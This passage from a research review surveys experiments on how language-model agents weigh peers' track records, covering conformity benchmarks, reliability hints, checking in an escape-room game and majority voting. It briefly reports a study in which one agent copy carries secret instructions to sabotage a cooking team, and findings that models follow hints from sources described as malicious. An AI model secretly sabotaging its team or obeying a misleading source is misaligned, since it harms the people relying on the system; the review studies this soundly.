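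One experiment shows why similar behaviour isn't enough to establish a common cause. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave 800 agents, all running Llama-3.3-70B, a task that 764 people had already done. Each player chose among nine locations, where larger rewards came with a greater risk of attack by a predator. Players completed 120 rounds alone and then 60 in pairs, in which partners shared the outcome determined by the midpoint of their two choices. The prompts gave the agents different attitudes to risk so that partners would often disagree.

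Among both people and agents, the more cautious partner became bolder and the bolder one more cautious. People adjusted more when they were far from their partner, and they responded when the partner had just moved toward them. Agents responded to distance only about a fifth as strongly, and Okada and colleagues found no statistically detectable response by agents to the partner's last move. In a model fitted to the choices, people gave their partner's outcome an average weight of 0.34, while agents gave it 0.21. The estimated weight was zero or negative for 42% of the agents.

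After each round, the players also divided the credit or blame between themselves and their partner. People who gave more weight to their partner's outcome tended to show less bias in their own favour. Among agents, this relationship was weaker and no longer significant after Okada and colleagues accounted for the distance between the partners. An agent's stated view of its partner may therefore predict its actions poorly, which is another reason to be cautious about the interviews in BenchForm.

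The experiment can't show whether people would do better than models under the Doubt protocol. It covers only one model, and its task had no correct answers, so neither people nor agents could learn that a partner was often wrong. To find out, researchers would have to give people and models the same earlier rounds, feedback and final question, and compare how often each group abandons a correct answer that its distrusted peers share.

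## Experiments in which models make too little of a peer's record

The agents that Okada and colleagues paired up hardly reacted to what their partner had just done, whereas in BenchForm a single wrong round made some models reject correct answers. Three recent sets of experiments are closer to Okada and colleagues' result. In these experiments, models often accepted a correct answer from a peer with a bad record, and small models moved toward an answer even when the prompt described its source as always wrong.

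### KAIROS

*Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2026) introduced KAIROS, a benchmark that imitates a quiz contest between a model and its peers. The prompt's wording is almost the same as BenchForm's. The model sees four earlier rounds with three to six other players, then must give only its answer to the current question, so it can't reason in writing first.

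Unlike in BenchForm, the researchers build the peers' answers around the model's own. They first ask the model each question several times without peers to find its answer and how sure it is. The peers' trust level is the share of earlier rounds in which they agreed with the model, from 0 to 100%. Because this measures agreement rather than accuracy, a peer at 0% may have been right whenever the model was wrong. But Qwen2.5-14B answered about 64% of the benchmark's questions correctly without peers, so if the earlier questions were about as hard, peers who always disagreed with it were wrong at least about 64% of the time.

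In the current round, the peers behave in one of three ways. Under *support*, they repeat the model's own answer, right or wrong. Under *oppose-easy* and *oppose-hard*, they contradict it with an answer that makes it easier or harder for the model to end up right. If the model's own answer was wrong, oppose-easy peers give the correct one. Oppose-hard peers seem to give another wrong answer, since Qwen2.5-14B corrected only about 14% of its mistakes in that condition.

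These are the percentages of questions that Qwen2.5-14B got right after seeing its peers:

| Model's answer alone | Peers' current answer | Trust level 0% | Trust level 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The same (support) | 95.4 | 99.2 |
| Right | Wrong (oppose-easy) | 73.6 | 51.2 |
| Right | Wrong (oppose-hard) | 67.5 | 54.0 |
| Wrong | Correct (oppose-easy) | 67.1 | 72.5 |
| Wrong | The same mistake (support) | 9.2 | 2.9 |

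The first row, at a trust level of 0%, most closely matches the Doubt protocol. Peers who have always disagreed with the model now share its correct answer, and the model gives that answer up only 4.6% of the time. In BenchForm, the related models Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B gave up their correct answers 28% and 30% of the time. Receptivity, in the fourth row, is only about five points higher with peers who always agreed with the model than with peers who never did.

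An agent that inferred its peers' reliability from how often they agreed with it would distinguish the two groups much more sharply. Suppose the agent is right 64% of the time on questions with four options, and its mistakes are independent of its peers'. Four disagreements then favour a peer reliability of 0.2 over 0.9 by about 13 to 1, while four agreements favour 0.9 by about 47 to 1. A peer with a reliability of 0.2 does worse than guessing, so its choice of an answer is slight evidence against that answer. When such peers' answers were correct, Qwen2.5-14B adopted them about two thirds of the time.

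The record did affect how often the model gave in to wrong peers. It kept about 74% of its right answers when oppose-easy peers had always disagreed with it, and 51% when they had always agreed. So a bad record protected the model from errors without making it miss many more corrections. This may be because the model was less sure of the answers it got wrong and followed almost any peer on those questions.

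Song and colleagues also trained small Qwen and Llama models on this kind of task. After training on prompts paired with correct answers, the models gave up right answers about 16 percentage points more often and corrected mistakes about seven points more often. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, brought the rate of giving up right answers back to about its original level and kept the improvement in correcting mistakes. The gains came mostly from changes in how the models handled peers in general, rather than from learning to use the record.

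### The Flip test

In the main test in *Epistemic Context Learning*, one of two peers is always right and the other is always wrong. In a variant called Flip, they swap roles in the current round, so the peer that had always been wrong is now right. A model that relied on the record would follow the peer that is now wrong and lose most of its accuracy, while a model that ignored the record would do as well as before.

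The researchers trained two models with three billion parameters on the ordinary version, in which the peers do not swap, and rewarded them only for correct final answers. During training, a model could have earned every reward by copying the peer with the good record. The tests were Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and LiveCode, a set of programming questions. In one condition the model saw only the peers' current answers, and in the other it also saw their reasoning. The results are percentages of correct answers:

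| Test and model | Answers only | Answers only, Flip | With reasoning | With reasoning, Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500, Qwen2.5-3B | 73.0 | 62.2 | 86.5 | 81.1 |
| Math500, Llama3.2-3B | 43.2 | 51.4 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| LiveCode, Qwen2.5-3B | 75.7 | 67.6 | 86.5 | 89.2 |
| LiveCode, Llama3.2-3B | 59.5 | 51.4 | 83.8 | 85.1 |

With reasoning, the swap made almost no difference. All the percentages are multiples of 1/74, so each test set probably has 74 questions, which would make the fall from 86.5% to 81.1% a difference of four answers. Without reasoning, the average loss was about five points, still far less than a model guided by the record would lose.

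The models did rely on their peers, though. In another condition, where both peers were wrong in the current round, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on Math500 fell to 48.7% with reasoning and 5.4% without it, compared with 64.9% for a copy trained to answer alone. It chose between the peers' answers by what they had just written, not by how often they had been right.

By the Doubt protocol's standard this looks like success, because the models readily accepted a correct answer from a source that had always failed. But they would be just as open to a wrong answer from that source. In the ordinary version they scored at most 86.5%, even though the record pointed to the correct answer every time. Choosing by the argument is sensible on a mathematics problem when the reasoning is visible, but much less so when the peers give bare answers and the model can't solve the problem itself.

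### Judging the peers before seeing the question

The researchers' remedy has two steps. The model first sees only the history and writes a profile of the peers. A new prompt then replaces the history with this profile and adds the current question and the peers' answers. Because the model writes the profile before it sees the current answers, a persuasive argument can't influence its view of who is reliable.

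This division helped even without training. On LiveCode, when Qwen2.5-3B saw only the peers' answers, its score rose from 50.0% to 75.7%. The researchers then trained each step with its own reward. In the first step, the model earned 1 for correctly naming the most trustworthy peer and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earned a reward for the correct answer. With both rewards and access to the peers' reasoning, Qwen2.5-3B reached 100% on both tests. A model that simply copies the reliable peer gets the same score, so the result shows that Qwen2.5-3B had learned whom to follow, not that it had become better at mathematics.

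The naming reward worked only when the two steps were separate. When the researchers added it to training on a single prompt, accuracy on Math500 with bare answers fell from 73.0% to 62.2%. The model had learned to guess the reliable peer from features of the current round and no longer learned from the history.

A larger evaluation tested newer models with four peers on MMLU-Pro questions, most of which have ten options, and GPQA questions, which have four. In the "adversarial" version, one peer is always right and the other three give answers with deliberate errors. Working alone, Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.6% on MMLU-Pro. It scored 84.4% when it saw only the peers' answers, without their history, and 97.8% with the remedy. In the "natural" version, where the peers are four different models trying to answer correctly, the remedy helped less and sometimes lowered scores. Gemini 3 Flash had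 little to gain because the strongest peer was another copy of itself.

The newer models could also judge peers by their records when the prompt asked them to. Although the history doesn't mark which earlier answers were correct, Gemini 3 Flash identified the reliable peer 97.8% of the time on MMLU-Pro and 92.5% on GPQA. After training, Qwen3-4B did so 52.5% of the time on GPQA, about twice the 25% expected from guessing.

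### When the remedy meets a distrusted peer who is right

A model that has just written down whom to trust might be expected to do badly when the trusted peer fails. The researchers tested this by running Flip on the adversarial version. These are the accuracies, in per cent, with bare answers and with the model naming the most trustworthy peer:

| Model | Test | Alone | Remedy, record holds | Remedy, Flip |
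|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | MMLU-Pro | 85.6 | 97.8 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPQA | 90.0 | 97.5 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | MMLU-Pro | 80.0 | 87.8 | 77.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | GPQA | 77.5 | 82.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | MMLU-Pro | 80.0 | 87.8 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPQA | 82.5 | 85.0 | 75.0 |

The GPQA test has only 40 questions. Gemini 3 Flash answered 36 correctly alone and 14 under Flip, so it lost at least 22 of those 36 correct answers (61%). That share is close to the CR-D of Gemma2-27B and Llama3-70B in BenchForm. When the model wrote a free summary of the peers instead of a single name, its accuracy under Flip was higher on GPQA (50.0%) but lower on MMLU-Pro (46.7%).

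The model may have accepted a wrong answer because of a peer's good record, refused a right one because of a peer's bad record, or both, so these losses don't show that it had turned against the distrusted peers. When the profile is only a name, it contains nothing about the other three peers, which makes the first explanation more likely. A test with no trusted peer in the current round would separate the two explanations.

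Some of the losses may be reasonable. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of the right answer and considers the other options equally likely. One peer has been right on all five earlier questions and now gives a wrong answer. Another has been wrong on all five and now gives the right one. With a uniform prior, their estimated reliabilities are 6/7 and 1/7. On a question with four options, the agent's odds for the right answer against that wrong one fall from 27:1 to 3:4, so it should switch to the wrong answer. With ten options, they fall from 81:1 to 9:4, so it should keep its own. This calculation leaves out the other two peers, but it suggests that Gemini 3 Flash's losses on MMLU-Pro are harder to defend than those on GPQA.

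The researchers regard the fall under Flip as confirmation that the models use their profiles, but it is also a drawback of the method. On GPQA, compared with working alone, the remedy raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by 7.5 points when the record held and lowered it by 55 points when the record flipped. If those were the only two possibilities, the record would have to hold on at least 88% of questions for the remedy to be worthwhile. On MMLU-Pro, the threshold would be about 61%. *Epistemic Context Learning* warns against relying too much on peers who later fail or become compromised.

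GPT-5-mini lost much less than Gemini 3 Flash, although it identified the reliable peer about as well. The researchers suggest that it checks a trusted peer's answer against its own knowledge. If so, a model can learn from a peer's record without giving up its own judgment. However, GPT-5-mini also gained less from the record when the peers continued to perform as they had before.

### Reliability stated as a percentage

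In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models correctly use a stated reliability figure. They gave the models four-option MMLU questions with and without a hint suggesting an answer, which could be right or wrong, and compared how often the models chose that answer. The models reasoned in writing before answering.

The measure is the shift in log-odds. If *p* is the probability of the suggested answer without the hint and *q* its probability with the hint:

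shift = log(q / (1 − q)) − log(p / (1 − p))

A shift of 2 raises a probability from 50% to 88%, or from 10% to 45%. A shift of zero means the hint had no effect, and a negative shift means the model moved away from the suggested answer.

In the main experiment, the hint was a sentence such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)." It produced an average shift toward that answer of 2.40 for Qwen3.5-2B and 2.08 for Gemma 4 E2B, compared with 3.86 and 3.42 for a professor's hint. The shift was nearly the same whether the model had initially considered the answer likely or unlikely, and the other three options kept roughly their relative proportions. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of the reported answer by a factor that depends only on the source. Qwen's factor for a dog was about 11, which would be correct for a source that is right 79% of the time. In its reasoning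 about the harmonics of an organ pipe, the model suggested that the dog might know basic physics.

A dog is only a label, and a model might suppose that the user had some reason to mention it. So Guo and colleagues replaced it with an independent predictor that is correct with a stated probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. Bayes' rule then gives an exact shift of log(3r / (1 − r)). This is the logarithm of the factor that applied to the accountant's colleagues, here with four options. The shift should be zero when *r* is 25%, where the predictor is guessing, and negative below that.

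| Stated reliability | Shift under Bayes' rule | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 2.10 |

If a predictor is right 0% of the time, its answer must be wrong. Yet Qwen chose that answer in 79% of its responses and Gemma in 73%, compared with 49% without the prediction. As the predictor's stated reliability rises from 5% to 95%, the correct shift in log-odds increases by 5.89. Qwen's shift increased by 1.46, about a quarter of that, and Gemma's by 0.40, about 7%. Gemma therefore also gave too little weight to a predictor that is right 95% of the time. Both models reacted mainly to being given an answer, and only slightly to the predictor's stated reliability.

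Both models could move away from a suggestion. When a professor thought the answer was *not* X, the average shift was −3.1 for Qwen and −1.5 for Gemma. Their difficulty seems to be working out that very low reliability means much the same as "not". The response also didn't reverse when the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", where the average shift was still about +0.44 in both models. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes rejected the suggestion because of its source and sometimes treated it as an instruction to obey.

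Guo and colleagues propose training as a possible cause. Suppose a model receives a reward *R* for choosing the suggested answer and is penalised, with weight β, for departing from its earlier behaviour. Its best policy is to add R/β to that answer's log-odds, whoever suggested it. They trained a very small model this way on invented questions, with R = 1 and β = 0.6, so the ideal increase was 1.67 for every source. The trained model followed even a source whose hints contained no information, though it followed an informative one more. This could explain why the shifts in the table start so high and rise so little, but the experiment doesn't establish that Qwen or Gemma learned their behaviour this way.

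### Why BenchForm found the opposite

Small models that follow a source described as always wrong seem hard to reconcile with Llama3-70B, which gave up 70% of its right answers when distrusted peers shared them. But the experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | BenchForm, Doubt | KAIROS | Flip | Stated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model knows about the source | Five rounds, all wrong | Four rounds, with agreement from 0 to 100% | Five rounds, one peer always right | A percentage |
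| Current answers | Six peers, all correct | Three to six peers | Two or four peers who disagree | One source |
| Can the model reason in writing? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Models tested | 7 to 405 billion parameters, and two GPT models | Mainly small and medium-sized | 3 billion parameters; larger ones only with the remedy | About 2 billion parameters |

Unanimity is probably part of the explanation, and Weng and colleagues tested it. When they split the peers into two groups of three with opposite records and opposite current answers, nearly the same design as Flip, Llama3-70B's CR-D fell from 69.9% to 32.6%. So BenchForm also provides evidence that a model can neglect a record when its peers disagree. The largest change came between six agreeing peers and five, so a single peer with a good record and a wrong answer, which Flip always includes, was enough to make Llama3-70B accept the correct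 answer much more often.

The type of model can't be the whole explanation, because Llama3.1-8B was tested in both BenchForm and KAIROS. In BenchForm, it had the highest CR-D of any model, 91.2%. In KAIROS, every model kept its right answers most reliably when the peers supported them, whatever the trust level. On the KAIROS questions from BIG-Bench Hard, which BenchForm also uses, Llama3.1-8B scored 55.4% alone and 47.3% with peers, averaged over all the peers' behaviours. Under Doubt in BenchForm, it scored 6.3%.

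KAIROS also makes it unlikely that BenchForm's models rejected correct answers only because they had no room to reason. Qwen2.5-14B couldn't reason in writing either, and it still kept 95% of the right answers that its least trusted peers shared. The peers' reasoning may have some influence. In Flip, the record had a larger effect when the models saw answers without reasoning, as in BenchForm, but the difference was only a few points and the test sets were small.

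The most obvious untested difference is the invented "You" lines, which contradict the peers in every round of a Doubt history. The history printed in *Epistemic Context Learning* contains only the questions and the peers' answers, so the model has no pattern of contradiction to continue. If that pattern causes much of the Doubt effect, deleting the "You" lines should bring BenchForm's results closer to those of Flip. The peers' records also differ. A peer with a trust level of 0% in KAIROS has disagreed with the model's real answers, some of which were wrong, whereas BenchForm's peers have answered wrongly every time.

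The number of answer options could also matter. Nearly half of BenchForm's tasks have only two, which is when reversing a distrusted answer is easiest to justify, while the stated-reliability study used four and MMLU-Pro mostly has ten. No experiment has varied the number of options while keeping the record fixed. More options could explain why a model doesn't reverse a distrusted answer, but not why it moves toward the answer of a source that is certain to be wrong.

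The evidence that models neglect a record is also weakest for the models that people now use. Guo and colleagues tested only very small models, because their method requires hundreds of responses to each question. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini saw either no history or a profile instead. They never saw the raw history and the current question in a single prompt, as the small models did, so it is unknown whether they would neglect the record without a profile. Their response to the profile suggests that a plain statement about who is reliable can have a large effect on a capable model. But that statement compared several peers, whereas the percentages described a single source. An experimenter would have to give one model the same record twice, first as five rounds of answers and then as a number, to find out whether the difference comes from the model or from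 the form of the information.

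## Checking a distrusted peer instead of rejecting it

Under the Doubt protocol, a model can act on its distrust only by choosing a different answer. The accountant could also look up the rule in the tax code before answering, to check whether the six colleagues are right this time.

Disbelieving an answer and paying to check it are separate decisions. An accountant may look up a rule because colleagues who are probably wrong could still be right, or because a mistake would be expensive even though they are probably right. So the number of checks doesn't directly measure what an agent believes. But if the price of a check and the stakes stay the same and only the peer's record changes, a change in checking shows how the agent uses that record.

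### Fewer checks as a sign of trust

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring. It simulates repeated games in which a player has to give up some of its payoff to find out whether its partner cooperated. One strategy checks every round until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set margin, and then checks only occasionally. If one of those occasional checks reveals a defection, the strategy checks every round for the rest of the game. This definition of trust suits language models because it depends only on what an agent does, not on its internal state.

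Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, uses a similar measure in an escape-room game. Four agents need a password made up of the answers to four arithmetic puzzles, and each agent knows only its own puzzle. For the other three puzzles, it can see which agents support an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Each agent starts with four coins, and an agent that escapes scores the number of coins it has left.

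Agents A, B and C all run the model under test. Agent D follows a script that makes it right in some games and wrong in others, which Chen chose in advance. As in BenchForm, nobody announces D's mistakes. The other agents can infer a mistake if an agent checks D's puzzle and gets a different answer, or if a volunteer dies.

Models differ in how cautious they are initially, so Chen compares each one with a memoryless version of itself, which has no information about earlier games. The version with memory carries a running summary from game to game. The comparison uses only games in which D is right, so every check of D in the table below is a check of a correct answer. The table gives the total number of checks per game by all three agents.

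| Model | Checks, no memory | Checks, D always right | Checks, D wrong in game 1 | Share aimed at D, no memory | Share aimed at D, D wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
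| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

With a reliable D, the first four models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini made a smaller cut, and Chen's paper is inconsistent about whether it is statistically significant. These reductions don't measure trust in D alone, because the models also had several games' evidence about their other teammates. Sonnet, for example, made 24% of its checks on D both with no memory and with a D that was always right, so it seems to have checked the whole team less.

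### Who gets checked after a failure

After D's single mistake, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a much larger share of their checks at D. The two Claude models didn't, and Chen concludes that they respond to a failure by rechecking everyone. The best evidence comes from runs in which D was right for three games and then wrong in games 4 and 5. Opus made 2.5 checks per game in those runs, compared with 1.3 when D was always right, and Sonnet made 2.9, compared with 2.2.

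The evidence from a single early mistake is weaker. Sonnet made 2.2 checks per game whether or not D had failed in the first game, so there is no sign of extra suspicion toward anyone. The comparison may hide a small effect, though, because the average for a reliable D includes the first game, when agents have no record of their peers, while the average for a D that failed excludes it.

When D was wrong in both of the first two games, the Claude models also stopped spreading their checks evenly and used more than half of them on D. For Opus, that comes to about 1.2 checks of D per game, roughly the same as with no memory at all. So after two failures and a run of correct answers, Opus was about as careful with D as with a peer it knew nothing about. In BenchForm, by contrast, models treated peers with a bad record much worse than unknown peers. Those bad records were worse than D's, though,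 since D was right in nine of the 11 games.

### Recovery after failures

In Chen's runs, the models' trust, like people's, was easier to lose than to regain. Within a few games, the models checked a partner with a clean record less often. They were slower to reduce checks on a partner that began with a mistake, and most had not returned to their lowest level of checking by the eleventh game.

Slow recovery isn't necessarily a bias, because an agent that simply counted D's successes and failures would also recover slowly. With a uniform prior, three correct answers raise a source's estimated reliability to 4/5. A source that began with a mistake needs seven correct answers to reach the same estimate.

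Counting can't explain why the timing of the failures mattered. Chen compared runs with the same number of failures at different points, and measured the share of checks aimed at D:

| Games in which D was wrong | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 24% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 and 2 | 53% | 57% |
| 1 and 5 | 37% | 24% |
| 4 and 5 | 27% | 39% |

An agent that counts errors would reach the same estimate, 10/13, in all three cases with two failures. An agent that gives recent errors more weight should be more suspicious when the second failure comes in game 5 than when it comes in game 2. Both Claude models were more suspicious when it came in game 2. Chen suggests that the running summary reduces two failures in a row to a simple account of D as unreliable, which rarely happens with two separate failures. The total number of checks was almost the same in both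 cases, so the timing mainly changed where the models looked.

The last row fits less well with the idea that adjacent failures are worse. Opus aimed a smaller share of its checks at D after failures in games 4 and 5 than after failures in games 1 and 5. The smaller average includes three games before D had made any mistake, which lowers it. But even in games 9 to 11, Opus aimed only 39% of its checks at D after failures in games 4 and 5, compared with 55% after failures in games 1 and 2. For Opus, the failures coming early may matter as much as their being adjacent. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a larger share of their checks at D after the later pair of failures than after the earlier pair. For GPT-5.1, the shares in games 9 to 11 were 92% and 82%.

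Another possible explanation is that the agents didn't notice every failure. By game 5, a model may have almost stopped checking D. If D is then wrong and a volunteer dies, the survivors know that some part of the password was wrong but not necessarily which part. The agents may therefore remember fewer mistakes than the schedule has D make. An experimenter could rule this out by announcing each mistake.

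Chen ran each schedule with failures only ten times per model and the schedule without failures five times, so small differences between models mean little. The game also has just one scripted partner and very easy puzzles.

### The cost of checking too much

GPT-5.1 scored highest under all six schedules, from 3.8 coins per agent with a reliable D to 2.6 after three early failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest, between 0.7 and 1.2. In the runs with failures, Flash made 5.6 checks per game and 44% of its agents survived, compared with 1.9 checks and 84% for GPT-5.1. Of the deaths among Flash's agents, 99% came from rounds when nobody volunteered a password.

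The rules of the game partly explain this. An agent can take only one action per round, so a check uses up a turn as well as a coin, and delay risks a random death. Flash may also be worse at judging when it has enough information, regardless of how much it trusts its teammates. The best amount of checking depended on the partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly as well as GPT-5.1 when D was reliable, but when D failed twice at the start, its score fell to 1.9 coins, below both Claude models.

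Watching for bad peers can reduce a team's output even when there is no explicit penalty for checking. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, had four copies of GPT-5.4-mini cook soup together in a video game. In some runs, one copy had secret instructions to disrupt the work. The researchers told the other agents either just to point out bottlenecks or also to identify who was causing them. Asking for a culprit helped against the type of disruption hardest to detect, but it reduced the team's output by 37.5% when nobody was disrupting the work.

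### What a check is worth

Chen's game has no calculated optimum, so it can show that a model checks less than before but not whether it checks the right amount. Decision theorists calculate the right amount from the *value of information*, which is how much a check is expected to improve the decision that follows it:

value of a check = expected cost of deciding now − expected cost of deciding after the check

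The second cost leaves out the price of the check. If the value is higher than the price, the check is worth buying.

Suppose a wrong answer about the expense would cost the accountant $100. The accountant was 80% sure that it was deductible, but that confidence falls to 40% after the six distrusted colleagues agree that it is. Answering no now has an expected cost of $40, so looking up the tax code is worth up to $40 if it settles the question for certain. If the same colleagues had been right five times out of five, their agreement would have raised the accountant's confidence to 96%, and the check would be worth only $4. The colleagues' bad record is therefore a better reason to check their answer than to reject it.

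A check is worth nothing if no result could change the decision. Suppose the accountant asks another adviser, who is right 60% of the time, instead of consulting the tax code. If this adviser says yes, the accountant's confidence in yes rises from 40% to 50%, which is still no reason to prefer yes to no. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a related result for an agent that can act on a stored memory, decline to act or run a fallible check. If acting on a false memory would do enough damage, acting is too risky even after the check confirms the memory, so the agent should decline without checking.

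### Models that buy too much protection

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) compared models' decisions with the best possible ones. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner or pay for a safeguard. Each prompt states all the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the cheapest choice for each decision.

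In one scenario, a partner can do a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another X. Its skill at each type is separate and initially has a 70% chance of being high. It succeeds 90% of the time with high skill and 30% with low skill. For the last job, the model can delegate to the partner, whose failure would cost 12, or use a backup that always succeeds and costs 3.5. After the first job, a software change may also alter the partner's skill at X. If the partner succeeded at the first job, its chance of success at the last one is 73.5%, so the model should delegate, at an expected cost of 3.18. If it failed, the chance is 51% and the expected cost of delegating is 5.88, so the model should use the backup. The result of the Y job should not affect this choice.

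Across seven models, decision accuracy ranged from 80.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the best choice at all three points in 314 of the 324 scenarios. Sol's result shows that a language model can use a partner's record almost optimally, at least when the prompt states the rules this clearly.

The other models often paid for tests they didn't need. In 74 scenarios, the model could begin by testing one of two sources, and in 32 of these it was better not to. The seven models bought a test anyway in 108 of their 224 decisions in those 32 scenarios. In 61 of the 108, the test could not reduce later costs because the model's best next step would be the same whatever the result. The models made the opposite mistake much less often, skipping the test in 21 of the 294 decisions where it was worth buying.

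Some unnecessary tests provided useful information, but not enough to justify their price. In one scenario, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a junior source. The result would reduce the expected cost of later mistakes by only 0.046, so buying the test meant an expected net loss of about 0.25. Sol skipped the test, and the other six models bought it.

Chu and Huang also showed each model 36 pairs of histories to see whether its choice changed when the evidence did. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice in all 36 pairs, but both of its choices were optimal in only 31. One pair concerned a partner working under a basic contract. The cheapest choice overall is to keep that contract if the partner's work passes a quality check, and to switch to a more expensive one that rewards performance if it fails. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the performance contract after a pass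 and a still more expensive contract with guaranteed results after a failure. Both models were right to buy more protection after a failure, but they bought too much in both cases. Most studies of trust between agents look only at the direction of the change, which would not reveal this error.

The errors didn't come only from misjudging the partner. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states, so the models only had to choose what to do. In comparisons of decisions made after identical histories, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six earlier mistakes but made five new ones.

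### When a check can rescue a correct answer

Neither Chen nor Chu and Huang measured how often a model rejects a correct answer from a distrusted peer. Agents in the escape room can't see D's answer, so they can't choose the opposite of it. Chu and Huang judge decisions by their expected cost, not by whether the partner turned out to be right.

In the escape room, an agent that distrusts D can check D's answer instead of rejecting it. The agent can pay a coin to see the fourth puzzle, solve it, find that D was right and add its own support to D's answer. This also takes a turn, but the team keeps the correct answer. The check works because the puzzles are one- and two-digit arithmetic. If the agent can neither solve a question nor look up the answer, there may be nothing useful to buy. Written reasoning can serve as a cheaper check, but it has the same limit.

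The check also has to be good at spotting wrong answers. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses a 2023 experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones. These figures imply that acceptance multiplies the odds that a plan is valid by only about 1.16, while rejection divides them by about 8.6. If an agent thought a distrusted peer's plan was 40% likely to be valid, GPT-4's approval would raise that to only 44%. Rejection by such a checker can strengthen an agent's distrust, but approval does little to reduce it, even when the peer is right. Newer models probably judge plans better than GPT-4, but any checker that accepts most wrong answers would have the same problem.

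Models may also fail to check unless the prompt presents checking as an option, as it does in both studies. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents acting for different people or organizations worked together. They found no case in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to test a peer's factual claim. Some of those agents ran Claude Sonnet 5, which bought 29 of the 32 unnecessary tests in Chu and Huang's scenarios. Listing a test among the possible actions may therefore encourage testing. Shekkizhar and colleagues didn't vary the peers' track records, so agents might still start checking a peer they had seen fail.

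Checks can also reveal that a distrusted peer has improved, so Samani and Atkeson recommend continuing to send a source some questions, or checking a random sample of its answers, even when its estimated reliability is low. The benefit is easy to overlook because it comes later. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, a model could reserve the routes that two advisers recommended or rely on one adviser alone. Reserving both cost slightly less at first (1.837 against 1.860), but the model would learn only whether at least one route had worked. By relying on one adviser, it would learn whether that adviser was right, which lowered the expected cost over all three decisions from 9.28 to 8.68. Sonnet 5 reserved both routes. Chu and Huang also compared two versions of each of seven tasks. In one version, the model could learn about a source only by relying on it, and Sonnet 5 made the same kind of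 choice all seven times. In the other, it could pay for an explicit audit, and it made the best choice all seven times.

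## What distrust does to systems that combine several models' answers

When an agent rejects a correct answer without checking it, the system may still get the question right, because other agents may have given the same answer. The harm depends on whether the system takes a vote, holds a debate or leaves the decision to one agent.

### One distrustful agent among seven

Suppose a system consists of BenchForm's six peers and the subject agent, and all six peers have the correct answer. A plain majority vote is then right whatever the subject agent answers. It would still be right even if three of the seven agents rejected the correct answer.

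If the subject agent instead reads the six peers' answers and decides alone, the system is only as accurate as that agent is under the Doubt protocol. GPT-4o scores 58.7% under that protocol and 72.3% when it sees no peers. Llama3-70B scores 20.8% and 65.6%, respectively. Either system would be more accurate without the six peers, even though they answer every question correctly.

This is the worst case for a single decider, because Weng and colleagues made the peers right on every test question. In practice, peers with a bad record would often be wrong again. If all six were wrong, the vote would fail every time, while a distrustful decider might still be right. A vote therefore overrides distrust whether or not the distrust is justified. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which voting may cope better when one agent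 fails but can still be skewed by a biased majority.

Some systems end the discussion only when enough agents agree. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared thresholds of more than 50%, more than 66% and full agreement. In a group of seven, a single distrustful agent could block a decision only if full agreement were required, since the other six make up 86% of the group. The agents in this study had no reason for distrust and tended to be too agreeable. When they could approve any number of answers, they often approved all of them, and 59% of those debates ended without a decision.

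### Who revises, and in what order

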